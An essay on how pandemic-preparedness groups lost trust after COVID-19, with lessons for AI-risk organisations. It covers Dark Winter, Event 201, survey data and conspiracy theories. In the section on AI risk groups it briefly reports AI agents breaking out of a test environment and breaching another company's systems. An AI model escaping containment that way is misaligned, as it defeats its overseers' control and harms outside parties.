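# What the Backlash Against Pandemic Preparedness Teaches Groups Working on Catastrophic AI Risk

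## Preparedness groups, AI risk groups and the meaning of legitimacy

People who work on pandemic preparedness plan for severe outbreaks by studying dangerous pathogens, arguing for vaccine stocks and rehearsing hard decisions with the officials who would have to make them. Nonprofits and university centres run much of this rehearsal, though they have no authority to give orders. After COVID-19 arrived, strangers cited some of these groups' plans as proof that the groups had caused the pandemic, known about it in advance or profited from it. A younger field now does similar work on advanced AI. Its members write disaster scenarios, run exercises for officials and take money from some of the same donors. What should they learn from the groups that were blamed for the pandemic?

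Some of that blame rested on inventions and some on real faults, so much of the work lies in telling them apart.

### The preparedness organisations

The best-known preparedness group is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The epidemiologist D. A. Henderson founded it in 1998, after directing the smallpox eradication programme at the World Health Organization (WHO). Its *Our History* describes it as the first nongovernmental organisation to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and its biosecurity team runs exercises with the Munich Security Conference. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccine development. Unlike these groups, WHO has governments as its members, but its emergency staff do much of the same work, publishing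 exercise manuals and helping countries run simulations on request.

None of the four can close a school or detain a traveller. Federal law lets the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) hold and examine arriving travellers whom it suspects of carrying certain diseases, but Congress sets the agency's budget and courts can overrule its decisions. A preparedness organisation can only try to persuade others to act.

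*Unprepared*, Andrew Lakoff's history of global health emergencies, describes how advocates of biodefence struggled in the 1990s to win over security officials, who did not see disease as their responsibility and had never seen a mass biological attack. Written warnings had not persuaded the officials, so the advocates turned to scenario exercises, a method from Cold War planning.

### How a tabletop exercise works

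A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds, without actually deploying troops or opening clinics. Organisers write a script and recruit players, then give them pieces of scripted news, which WHO calls "injects", while the players debate what to do. Afterwards, players and organisers hold a debrief on what went well and badly, and the organisers usually publish findings and recommendations.

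Dark Winter, which four organisations ran at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001, shows each step. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had the idea. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of the centre wrote the exercise with two colleagues from the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security, and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City paid for it. The script opens on 9 December 2002 with 20 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City, 30 more suspected across three states and 12 million doses of vaccine in the country.

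Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played the CIA director, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Lakoff writes that the organisers picked them partly because serving officials would believe what they reported afterwards. Five working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference.

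According to the script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the players learned of events through briefings from organisers posing as deputies, memos to individual players that concerned only their own department, newspaper summaries, and five video clips of invented television news. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) explains that the organisers worked the players' decisions into the story where they could. But Lakoff notes that, given the size of the attack and the shortage of vaccine, no decision open to the players would have averted disaster. By the end the vaccine had run out, and the epidemic had reached 16,000 people in 25 states by the count in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002).

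O'Toole and colleagues drew their lessons from what players said and decided during the exercise, and from their later testimony and interviews. The lessons were that leaders did not know their options, that federal and state priorities could conflict, and that leaders would need the public's trust because stopping a contagious disease depends on what ordinary people do.

The exercise was also advocacy. Its designers said openly that they wanted to raise awareness among senior security experts and to "catalyze actions". Within a month Nunn told a House hearing that the country's lack of preparation was a real emergency. Few others paid attention until September. According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, Vice President Dick Cheney then watched the tapes and asked for a briefing while lower Manhattan was still smouldering. The Johns Hopkins centre says Dark Winter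 strongly influenced the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. But the centre is judging its own work, and the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came so soon after the exercise that it is hard to separate their effects from those of Dark Winter.

### The dispute over one number

Dark Winter's designers assumed that each smallpox patient would infect ten others. If nothing slows the spread, one case at that rate leads to 1,000 new cases in the third generation of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three others.

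Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar at the University of Maryland, objected that ten infections per case was three times the historical average, a criticism that the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) endorsed. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people and that it was "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate the sick. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001), by the CDC researchers Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, used a similar figure of three infections per case and found that quarantine alone could stop an outbreak, provided that authorities removed at least half of the people with overt symptoms each day.

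The designers had not made their figure up. They looked at 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and modelled theirs on Yugoslavia's in 1972. They could also argue that smallpox had never reached a population as mobile and as unvaccinated as the American one. But Lakoff reports that they chose the Yugoslav case because it would produce a cascading crisis, and not because it was the likeliest. (*Dark Winter and the spring of 1972*, a 2006 article in *Medical Anthropology*, adds that they took the epidemiology of that outbreak and left out the social conditions in which it had spread.)

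Picking a transmission figure for its dramatic result is defensible in a stress test, because players learn very little from an exercise in which the outbreak fizzles out on the first afternoon. But people can come to treat a stress test as an estimate. Players read on one briefing slide that "historically" a single case had infected 13 to 20 others. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, later referred to Dark Winter a number of times, and the government's plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people rested partly on mock scenarios and models. By then the designers' figure was part of an argument about actual vaccinations.

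### AI risk groups and their ties to biosecurity

AI risk groups are the researchers, nonprofits and funders who work on catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Redwood Research studies, among other things, how developers can keep control of AI systems that may be working against them. METR tests what AI systems can do. Neither has legal powers, and both depend on companies for access. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI brought in both groups, and three of their researchers spent six days on its premises, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports.

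The grant in that headline came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that mostly spends the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015, and it has funded biosecurity for much of that time. It gave the Johns Hopkins centre $16 million in January 2017, about $20.2 million in September 2019 and $10 million in 2023.

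Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) gives an unusually frank account of the reasoning behind the earliest of these three grants. The centre relied heavily on government contracts, which the funder thought limited its independence. The grant would reduce that reliance by raising the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to roughly $8 million, and staff would be freer to speak candidly. But it would also make the centre dependent on one donor, who would supply a little over $5 million a year, around two-thirds of the new budget. The centre cared less about global catastrophic risks than the funder did, but the funder was not particularly worried by the difference because the centre was open to its "ongoing input". Similar questions about AI risk groups have since grown into a political campaign, which a later section discusses.

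The fields also share people. Inglesby, who helped write Dark Winter, signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in 2025 alongside Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and staff from Anthropic and CEPI. The statement came out of NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, whose members include employees of Google DeepMind and Concordia AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now has its own AI programme. Its *AIxBio* lists more than a dozen submissions and briefings on AI policy since late 2023, most of them about models that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

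AI risk groups also use the methods of preparedness groups, writing scenarios and running exercises for officials. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, is a story of runaway AI progress that gives dates for its events. Readers have argued over whether to take it as a forecast, much as Lane and others argued over Dark Winter.

### Trust and legitimacy

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on what an organization says or does. Legitimacy means the belief that an organization has a right to its influence, whether or not one agrees with it. People often use the words interchangeably, but an organization can lose one and keep the other.

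Lane is an example of lost trust. He would not rely on the scenario behind the vaccination plan. He proposed that the same government carry out a smaller plan, vaccinating about 40,000 first responders and then only the contacts of infected people. He never suggested that the government had no right to set vaccination policy.

A quarrel in the Dark Winter exercise shows the reverse. As the epidemic spread and states began to seal their borders, one player urged the president to take federal command of the National Guard. "That's not your function," a governor objected. The attorney general answered that Appomattox, where the Confederate army surrendered in 1865, had settled the matter. The governor was disputing federal officials' right to decide, and did not accuse anyone of lying or of getting the epidemiology wrong.

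That was a game, but the same thing happens in real outbreaks. During several Ebola epidemics, foreign health workers flew home for treatment while their local colleagues stayed in poorly equipped wards. Grais (2026) observes in *Whose fears count?* that such decisions may be medically sound and still seem unfair to people. She argues that people's acceptance of a decision often depends less on agreeing with it than on believing that someone considered their concerns.

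Trust matters in practice. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply* cites research from the 2009 flu pandemic in which Britons who trusted their government's handling of it were more likely to wash their hands regularly and to isolate when ill. A group that loses trust can try to earn it back with better work. Legitimacy is harder for a nonprofit such as a think tank, which starts with little because nobody elects it. According to *Re-evaluating Our Knowledge of Health System Resilience During COVID-19*, only governments had enough legitimacy and capability to coordinate the response to COVID. A think tank can gain standing from the people it invites, as Dark Winter's organisers did from Nunn and Keating. But a meeting of powerful people rehearsing a catastrophe also fits a suspicious outsider's idea of a plot.

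*Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* stresses that people's judgements of legitimacy can differ from expert assessments even when information is plentiful, because dread and a sense of lost control strongly influence those judgements. If that is right, a group whose critics ask "who put you in charge?" will gain little from publishing another technical report.

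### Three kinds of complaint

The complaints against preparedness organisations fall into three kinds, and later sections keep them apart because each calls for a different reply.

False claims of intent are accusations that a group planned, wanted or secretly knew of a disaster. NTI faced such accusations in 2022, when monkeypox spread internationally a year after NTI had run an exercise about a fictional monkeypox pandemic. NTI replied that the similarity was "purely a coincidence" and explained how it had picked the virus. Evidence is the right answer to such claims, though it may not persuade everyone.

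A group can respond to true claims about its money and interests by disclosing the interest or giving it up, but it cannot honestly call those claims misinformation. Ken Alibek, a former head of the Soviet bioweapons programme, argued publicly for widespread smallpox vaccination while he was vice chairman of a company that researched treatments for biological weapons. His role at the company does not make him wrong about smallpox, but readers were entitled to know about it, and *Scientific American* reported it.

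Fair criticism of judgement is about the work itself, as in the dispute over Dark Winter's infection rate. Leitenberg and Lane accused the designers of making a bad assumption, and the proper response was to defend the number or change it.

In practice, critics mix the complaints together. Open Philanthropy made its second large grant to the Johns Hopkins centre in September 2019, and the following month the centre held Event 201, an exercise about a fictional coronavirus pandemic. Those dates are correct, but some people cite them together to suggest that the donor knew what was coming, which is false. If a spokesman answers only that claim, listeners will still wonder about the money.

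### Timeline, 2001 to 2026

The dates of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's exercises come from the Center itself. The other entries cover wider events that come up again in later sections.

- **June 2001:** Dark Winter, on a smallpox attack.
- **January 2005:** Atlantic Storm, in which former officials play transatlantic leaders facing another smallpox attack.
- **2015:** Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety.
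- **May 2018:** Clade X, on a severe pandemic.
- **October 2019:** Event 201.
- **January 2020:** WHO declares COVID-19 an international emergency.
- **March 2021:** NTI and the Munich Security Conference hold their monkeypox exercise.
- **2022:** Monkeypox spreads outside Africa, and social media users circulate NTI's report. In October the Johns Hopkins centre runs Catastrophic Contagion with WHO and the Gates Foundation.
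- **2024:** NTI convenes its first international forum on AI and biology.
- **2025:** *AI 2027* appears in April. In November Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **May 2026:** WHO declares an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By July, reports of hantavirus infections have also set off comparisons with COVID.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face.

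## How far trust fell after COVID, and trust in whom

Americans' trust in health authorities fell twice after 2020. The first decline came during the pandemic, mostly among Republicans. The second, mostly among Democrats, began in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. took charge of the federal health agencies. Anyone who treats the period from 2020 to 2026 as a single decline is likely to blame the wrong people for half of it.

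### Five surveys and their questions

How far trust appears to have fallen depends a lot on what pollsters asked. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's series on scientists in general, which asks how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In October 2025, 5,111 adults answered.

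Three other series cover the CDC. In *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026), KFF, a health policy research organisation, asks whether people trust the agency for reliable information about vaccines (1,426 adults in January 2026). In 2020 it asked about the coronavirus instead. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asks how confident people are that the CDC provides trustworthy information about public health (1,904 adults in August 2026). *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports a poll on trust in the agency's health recommendations (2,205 adults in spring 2026).

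The largest survey measured trust in doctors. In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 443,455 people in 24 rounds. They recruited through commercial online panels, while the other four pollsters used panels built by random sampling.

| Series | Trust in | First reading | 2024 or early 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
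| Kennedy and Kikuchi | Scientists | 87% (April 2020) | 76% (October 2024) | 77% (October 2025) |
| KFF | CDC | 85% (2020, on coronavirus) | above 57% (early 2025, on vaccines) | 47% (January 2026, on vaccines) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | CDC | 71–77% (2021, range for CDC, FDA and NIH) | 72% (September 2024) | 61% (August 2026) |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | CDC | about 75% (2022) | 77% (spring 2025) | 50% (spring 2026) |
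| Perlis and colleagues | Physicians and hospitals | 71.5% (April 2020) | 40.1% (January 2024) | none |

The figures in the first four rows combine the top two answers, such as "a great deal" and "a fair amount". Perlis and colleagues count only people who said "a lot", which makes the fall they report look steeper than the others.

### The fall during the pandemic

In Pew's surveys, the national decline in trust in scientists is almost entirely among Republicans. In April 2020, 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. By December 2021 that share had fallen by 22 points, and it has barely changed since; in October 2025 it was 65%. The share among Democrats went from 91% in 2020 to 90% in 2025, according to Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*.

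KFF's figures on the CDC show a larger drop. In 2020, 90% of Republicans trusted the agency on the coronavirus, and by 2023 about 40% trusted it on vaccines. Some of that drop may come from the change of subject, since a person can trust the CDC on how a virus spreads but not on a vaccine. Among Democrats, 88% still trusted the agency in September 2023.

Perlis and colleagues found that trust in doctors fell in every age, sex and racial group. In their raw counts from 2023, 51% of Democrats trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot", compared with 39% of Republicans and 36% of everyone else. But most of the people who stopped answering "a lot" seem to have moved down only one step, to "some". The Annenberg centre's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the share answering "a lot" fell by 22 points before 2023, while the share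 answering either "a lot" or "some" fell by 6. On that second measure, trust in the CDC fell by nearly 20 points over the same period.

People did not turn against their own doctors either. Annenberg asks about "your doctor, nurse, or other primary health care provider", and confidence in them was 82–87% in 2021 and 2022 and 87% in August 2026. Annenberg's respondents may have been thinking of a person they knew, while those surveyed by Perlis and colleagues may have been thinking of an industry. Perlis and colleagues also asked people to explain their level of trust in doctors and hospitals, and used a language model to sort 200 answers from the least trusting. The most common complaint, made by 35%, was that medicine put money before patients. Another 27.5% complained of poor care or negligence.

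Annenberg's figures for trust in the CDC hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, which seems to contradict KFF's. The most likely reason is that Annenberg started asking in April 2021, a year into the pandemic, after much of the decline had already happened.

### The second fall, from 2025

Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. The CDC's director lost her job that August. The agency then cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, through changes made in October and others announced in January 2026.

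Confidence in the CDC among Annenberg's respondents had been steady for years, but then dropped by 11 points, and the share who were "very confident" fell from 29% to 13%. The Washington Times (2025) reported that confidence fell most among Democrats, from between 87% and 94% for the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024 to between 65% and 70% by August 2025.

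KFF and Harvard polls both show a collapse in Democrats' trust in the CDC, but they differ on which party now trusts it more. In KFF's January 2026 poll, Democrats still trusted it more than Republicans did, by 55% to 43%. In Harvard's poll two months later, only 34% of Democrats trusted the agency's recommendations, down from 92% a year before, while Republicans' trust rose from 63% to 67%. Question wording probably explains much of the difference. A Republican who approves of Kennedy may trust the CDC's recommendations but still be wary of anything it publishes about vaccines. A Democrat may think the agency's staff know their subject but distrust its recommendations, believing they now come from Kennedy. In a February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had confidence in the career scientists at the health agencies and 43% in the agencies' leaders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public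 confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026).

The falls in trust in doctors and in health agencies are easy to confuse, and the confusion sometimes suits the person making it. In December 2025, when a reporter asked Marty Makary, who then ran the FDA, about the drop in trust in his agency, he cited the figures from Perlis and colleagues, as if Americans were losing trust in medicine in general. Those figures stop in January 2024, a year before the administration he served took office, and trust in doctors has been roughly flat since 2023.

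### Why surveys cannot show the cause

Polls taken before and after the pandemic began can show how much trust in health authorities fell, but not how much each cause contributed. Everyone lived through the pandemic at once, so pollsters had no unaffected group for comparison. Within about a year, Americans experienced school closures, vaccine mandates, a bitter election, widespread online rumours, and official advice that sometimes went further than the evidence. Each of these could have lowered trust to some degree.

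Any fall in trust measured from April 2020 also includes some return to normal, because people tend to rally to authorities early in a crisis. Perlis and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans rating doctors' ethics highly rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020. A return to normal can't explain the whole fall, though, because Pew's figure for trust in scientists is still below its pre-pandemic level.

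Pearson notes that in Pew's surveys, confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials fell about as much as confidence in scientists between 2020 and 2023. Mask guidance doesn't easily explain the drop for police officers, who didn't write it. Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania concludes that science is caught up in a wider loss of faith in institutions.

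James Druckman, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, points out that the makeup of each party's supporters has also changed. Religious voters, who on average trust science less, have moved towards the Republicans over several decades, and graduates have moved towards the Democrats. A party's average trust in science can therefore fall without anyone changing their mind. This shift helps to explain the partisan gap that opened between about 2005 and 2010, but it was far too slow to cause a 22-point drop in twenty months.

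The evidence on the second fall is better. It started when the leadership changed, the two parties moved in different directions in Harvard's poll, and trust in people's own doctors held steady. Kennedy had predicted that the new vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health", but when KFF asked adults who had heard about it, 53% said it made them trust the agencies less and 14% said more. Even so, no poll can separate the effect of what Kennedy did from how Democrats would have felt about any Trump appointee. To do that, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or run experiments that randomly assign people to hear different messages.

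### Did science lose trust or influence?

Heidi Larson, who studies vaccine confidence at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and David Bersoff, head of research at the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that science has kept the public's trust but lost influence, contrary to the usual account. Bersoff has said that scientists are losing the influence battle "because they're outgunned". About three-quarters of people in large international surveys trust scientists. But in Edelman's 2024 survey of 28 countries, 74% also trusted "someone like me" to tell them the truth about new technologies, and 78% trusted friends and family. People who follow bad advice may have nothing against scientists, but they also listen to friends and family, whose advice is more vivid.

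If Larson and Bersoff are right, scientists should spend less effort proving their honesty and more working with family doctors, employers and religious leaders, whom people already listen to.

Larson and Bersoff are right about the level of trust. Even after the fall, Americans trust scientists about as much as the military and much more than journalists, business leaders and elected officials. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024. But most of the surveys that Larson and Bersoff cite are single readings from 2022 to 2024, which cannot show whether trust fell. When pollsters have repeated a question, they have usually found that strong trust weakened. The share of Americans with *a great deal* of confidence in the scientific community dropped sharply in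 2022.

Britain had something similar without Kennedy or the American parties. Herrick, Tryl and Henderson (2026), in *Britain talks trust in science*, found that 84% of Britons had at least some trust in science, but that only 34% trusted it "a lot", compared with 63% in 2020. That comparison is shaky, because the 2020 figure comes from a different survey of 1,000 people reached by landline. The long-running Public Attitudes to Science survey is a better guide. In 2019, 82% of British adults agreed that scientists want to make life better for the average person, and in 2025 only 70% did, according to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll*. The share who thought the scientific information they came across was "generally true" fell from 50% to 40%, as the Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* reports. (Even this series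 changed in between. The pollsters moved away from face-to-face interviews, and people are often more polite to an interviewer in the room.)

Weaker trust may itself mean less influence. In 2023, 86% of people who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" had taken a COVID vaccine, compared with 68% of everyone else. The link held when Perlis and colleagues adjusted for political party, though they can't show that trust caused the vaccinations. Someone who moves from "a lot" to "some" still counts as trusting in most headlines but may be less likely to act on advice. Larson and Bersoff's distinction is useful for science worldwide, but the CDC lost trust by any ordinary meaning of the word.

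### Threats against officials and laws against their powers

Hostility towards health officials went beyond poll answers to harassment. Johns Hopkins researchers surveyed more than 580 local health departments about the first year of the pandemic, and over half reported it. Winowiecki (2022), in *More than half of local public health departments were harassed during COVID*, reports nearly 1,500 incidents and 222 departures from posts. Social media backlash was by far the most common form, but some incidents were much worse. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, an analysis of press reports, includes a man who asked a sheriff for weapons and a place to duel the local health officer.

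Marian Moser Jones of Ohio State University and her colleagues interviewed 109 state and local officials for a study published in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Local, state public health officials overwhelmingly faced serious backlash during pandemic*, 76% of them had faced what the researchers call "extraordinary backlash", such as threats and harassment. A stranger in a grocery store threatened one woman and knew when her children played in the back yard. Several officials moved across the country for their safety. The 76% figure does not apply to health officials in general, because the team picked states partly for their differing levels of threats against officials.

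In her slides for *The Backlash Next Time*, Jones separates backlash from criticism, protest and even civil disobedience, all of which she treats as legitimate. The study's other category, "undermining backlash", is harder to defend. About 47% of the officials reported it, and it covers excessive requests for data, demands for policy changes and public questioning of their expertise. Some of that was surely bullying, but good critics also question officials' expertise in public, and the percentage doesn't show how much of it was fair.

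Between January 2021 and May 2022, state legislators passed 191 bills on public health authority, and all but 17 restricted it. Many of the restrictions applied only to COVID, so Michelle Mello of Stanford and her colleagues looked for laws that would outlast the pandemic. By April 2023 they had found 65 such laws in 24 states, according to Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024). Eleven states limited officials' power to restrict religious gatherings, seven limited their power to close businesses, five banned mask mandates, and four banned requirements for vaccination or proof of it. An earlier count, in KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, put the number of states that had restricted these powers at 26 or more. The totals differ because the researchers used different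 dates and definitions. By June 2026, at least 15 laws in 11 states had put new limits on declaring a health emergency, according to NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026).

These laws are more about legitimacy than trust. A legislator who makes a governor come back for a vote after 30 days can believe the governor was honest about the virus and still think that one person should not decide alone for that long. James Hodge, a professor of public health law at Arizona State University, told NPR that such checks build in accountability and that he was "fine with that". Mello and her colleagues are alarmed by most of the new laws but see merit in some, such as a requirement that officials explain their orders. They object to laws that rule out a measure before anyone knows what the next disease will be.

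### Preparedness organisations in the polls

None of these surveys names a preparedness organisation. KFF asks about the CDC, the FDA, state officials, local health departments, Kennedy and Trump. Annenberg comes closest, because it asks about Anthony Fauci, who led the federal institute for infectious disease research. In August 2026, 50% of Americans had confidence in the information he had given the public, down from 55% in April. CIDRAP's *Polls show Americans have lost confidence in federal government, public health leaders* reports that between the two polls he declined to answer a Senate committee's questions about COVID's origins. But Fauci was a famous government official, whereas most Americans have probably never had an opinion about the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI or CEPI. The same is surely true of METR and Redwood Research.

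So these polls don't support the claim that preparedness organisations lost the *public's* trust. But such a group can lose political protection even while public opinion holds steady or improves. Officials may stop accepting its invitations, legislators may stop defending its budget, and donors may leave when journalists start asking questions. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who think government spending on scientific research is worthwhile rose six points to 84%, mostly because more Republicans came to think so. In the same period, the administration proposed drastic cuts to that spending and began withdrawing the country from WHO.

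## Event 201: a coronavirus exercise in October 2019

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, then little known outside public health, ran Event 201, a tabletop exercise about a coronavirus pandemic. About ten weeks later, reports of an unknown pneumonia came out of Wuhan. Many more people outside the field have since seen footage of the exercise. People who believe in planned outbreaks have cited Event 201 ever since and have interpreted later exercises in light of it.

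### The exercise and its fictional virus

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote and ran the exercise. The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation co-hosted it, and Open Philanthropy paid for it. The centre's *Event 201* explains that the exercise got its name because the world sees roughly 200 epidemics a year, and a severe pandemic would be the 201st.

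Event 201 was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's first exercise on the economic damage of a pandemic, whereas Dark Winter had been about national security. Many of the 15 players therefore came from business. The centre's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) lists executives from Lufthansa, Marriott, UPS and Johnson & Johnson. Other players included a president of a Gates Foundation division, a deputy director of the US CDC, a former deputy director of the CIA, and George Gao, who ran China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention.

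Nearly 130 invited guests watched the exercise at the Pierre, a hotel near Central Park. Over three and a half hours, the players saw news reports from an invented channel called GNN, as Gizmodo's *We're Not Ready for the Next Pandemic* described that month, and staff briefed them between the clips. The players then discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and communications. The public livestream carried only the clips and briefings, and online viewers had a separate moderated discussion while the players talked. The centre later posted about three hours of video that included the players' discussions.

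In the exercise's scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian farms. It resembles the SARS virus, which killed 774 people in the 2003 outbreak, but people with mild symptoms spread it more easily. It spreads quickly in the crowded, poor districts of South American cities and reaches Portugal, the United States and China through air travel. Cases double every week at first. An antiviral drug helps the sick but does little to slow the spread, and no vaccine can be ready in the first year. The scenario ends after 18 months, with 65 million people dead.

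### Seven recommendations

The three hosts published their conclusions in mid-January 2020 in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response*. They asked governments to plan how to use companies' logistics in a pandemic, enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, and pay for the capacity to make more. They asked business leaders to lobby for preparedness, and lenders such as the World Bank to make more emergency money available.

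The hosts also recommended that countries keep travel and trade going even in a severe pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were rehearsing lockdowns. They complained that fear in past outbreaks had led to unjustified border measures and the closure of shops and other customer-facing businesses. Within three months, governments across the world were closing borders and businesses of this kind.

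The last recommendation, on misinformation, deserves more of the criticism it has received. The hosts wanted governments to work with traditional and social media companies on ways to "flood media" with accurate information, and wanted media companies to make sure that "false messages are suppressed". They did not say who would decide which messages were false, or what should happen when the authorities were mistaken. That is a serious gap in a new epidemic, when the evidence changes by the week. A reader can fairly criticise the hosts' judgement on this without believing in any plot.

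### How the theory spread

People on social media were already mentioning Event 201 in January 2020. On 24 January the conspiracy site InfoWars said in a headline that the Gates Foundation and others had "PREDICTED UP TO 65 MILLION DEATHS VIA CORONAVIRUS" in a simulation three months earlier. Below it, the site said that the foundation had funded the owner of a patent on the virus and was paying for vaccine research. FactCheck.org's *New Coronavirus Wasn’t ‘Predicted’ In Simulation* traced the patent to the Pirbright Institute, a British centre for livestock disease. The patent covers a weakened virus that infects chickens, and Pirbright said that the foundation's grants had not paid for that work.

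Russian state media took up the story in March. Zvezda, a news outlet owned by the defence ministry, quoted the director of a Moscow institute who said the exercise "directly" confirmed that Gates was involved. He argued that coronaviruses had not existed when it took place, so its author must be either Nostradamus or the virus's creator. In fact, coronaviruses already existed, and some cause common colds. The same article also suggested George Soros, the US military and American drug companies as culprits, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Military* (2020).

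Analysts disagree about how organised this was. Furlong's *Russian State TV Repeats Bizarre, Baseless Claims About Bill Gates And COVID-19* cites an EU report that described a "coordinated campaign" by Russian state media. *Weaponized* (Bandeira, Aleksejeva and colleagues, 2021) studied the wider claim that COVID was a bioweapon and found less coordination. Russian outlets mostly recycled theories already circulating elsewhere, and sometimes contradicted one another. Zvezda's first article blaming American weapons research, published on 20 January, had drawn 31 engagements on Facebook by April. If Bandeira and colleagues are right, Russia amplified a suspicion that already existed.

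The second *Plandemic* film, released on 18 August 2020, gave Event 201 its largest role. It opens with a montage of the exercise, and the director, Mikki Willis, later cuts between the players' talk of travel bans and misinformation and real news footage on the same subjects. BOOM's *Sequel to Plandemic movie falsely claims coronavirus is man-made* (2020) quotes him saying in the film that some participants are now "deeply involved in the real pandemic" and are profiting from it. Facebook and YouTube had removed his first film, roughly in line with Event 201's seventh recommendation. Willis used the removal in his publicity, calling the film "the most banned documentary of all time".

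Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the comedian Theo Von that the exercise showed officials already knew of COVID. Science Feedback rejected the claim in *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). But the story persisted, and in February 2025, the month he became health secretary, Crane (2025) repeated Kennedy's account of the "Germ Games" in testimony to North Dakota's legislature. Crane said that Gates funded and directed many of the simulations, and that their purpose was to practise using police powers and propaganda.

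The claim about funding is wrong for the two best-known exercises, since an Oklahoma institute paid for Dark Winter and Open Philanthropy paid for Event 201. Crane also complains that none of the simulations dealt with protecting constitutional rights. That is too sweeping for Dark Winter, where players argued about the powers of states and the federal government. The complaint has some merit for Event 201, since none of its seven recommendations mentions civil liberties.

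### The statement of 24 January 2020

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security responded on the day of the InfoWars headline with its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020). People had been asking whether Event 201 had predicted the outbreak in China. The centre said that the exercise was not a prediction, that the organisers had explicitly said so, and that they were not now forecasting 65 million deaths. It added that the inputs used to model the fictional virus were "not similar" to the real one.

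The centre quickly and clearly answered the question people were asking that week, and its answer was true. The number was frightening people, and the centre was right to say it was not a forecast. But InfoWars was already hinting at patents and vaccine money, and the centre did not address motive. It also did not say who had paid for the exercise, why the team had picked a coronavirus, or when work on the exercise had begun.

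The last two facts would have been the most useful. Eric Toner, who led the project and wrote most of the scenario, gave them to FactCheck.org seven months after the exercise, for *New 'Plandemic' Video Peddles Misinformation, Conspiracies* (2020). He said that preparation took about 14 months, which puts the start around August 2018, and that the team chose a coronavirus because it was one of the few believable candidates apart from flu. If the centre had said this in January, reporters would have had something to check, whereas with a bare denial they can only take the organisation's word.

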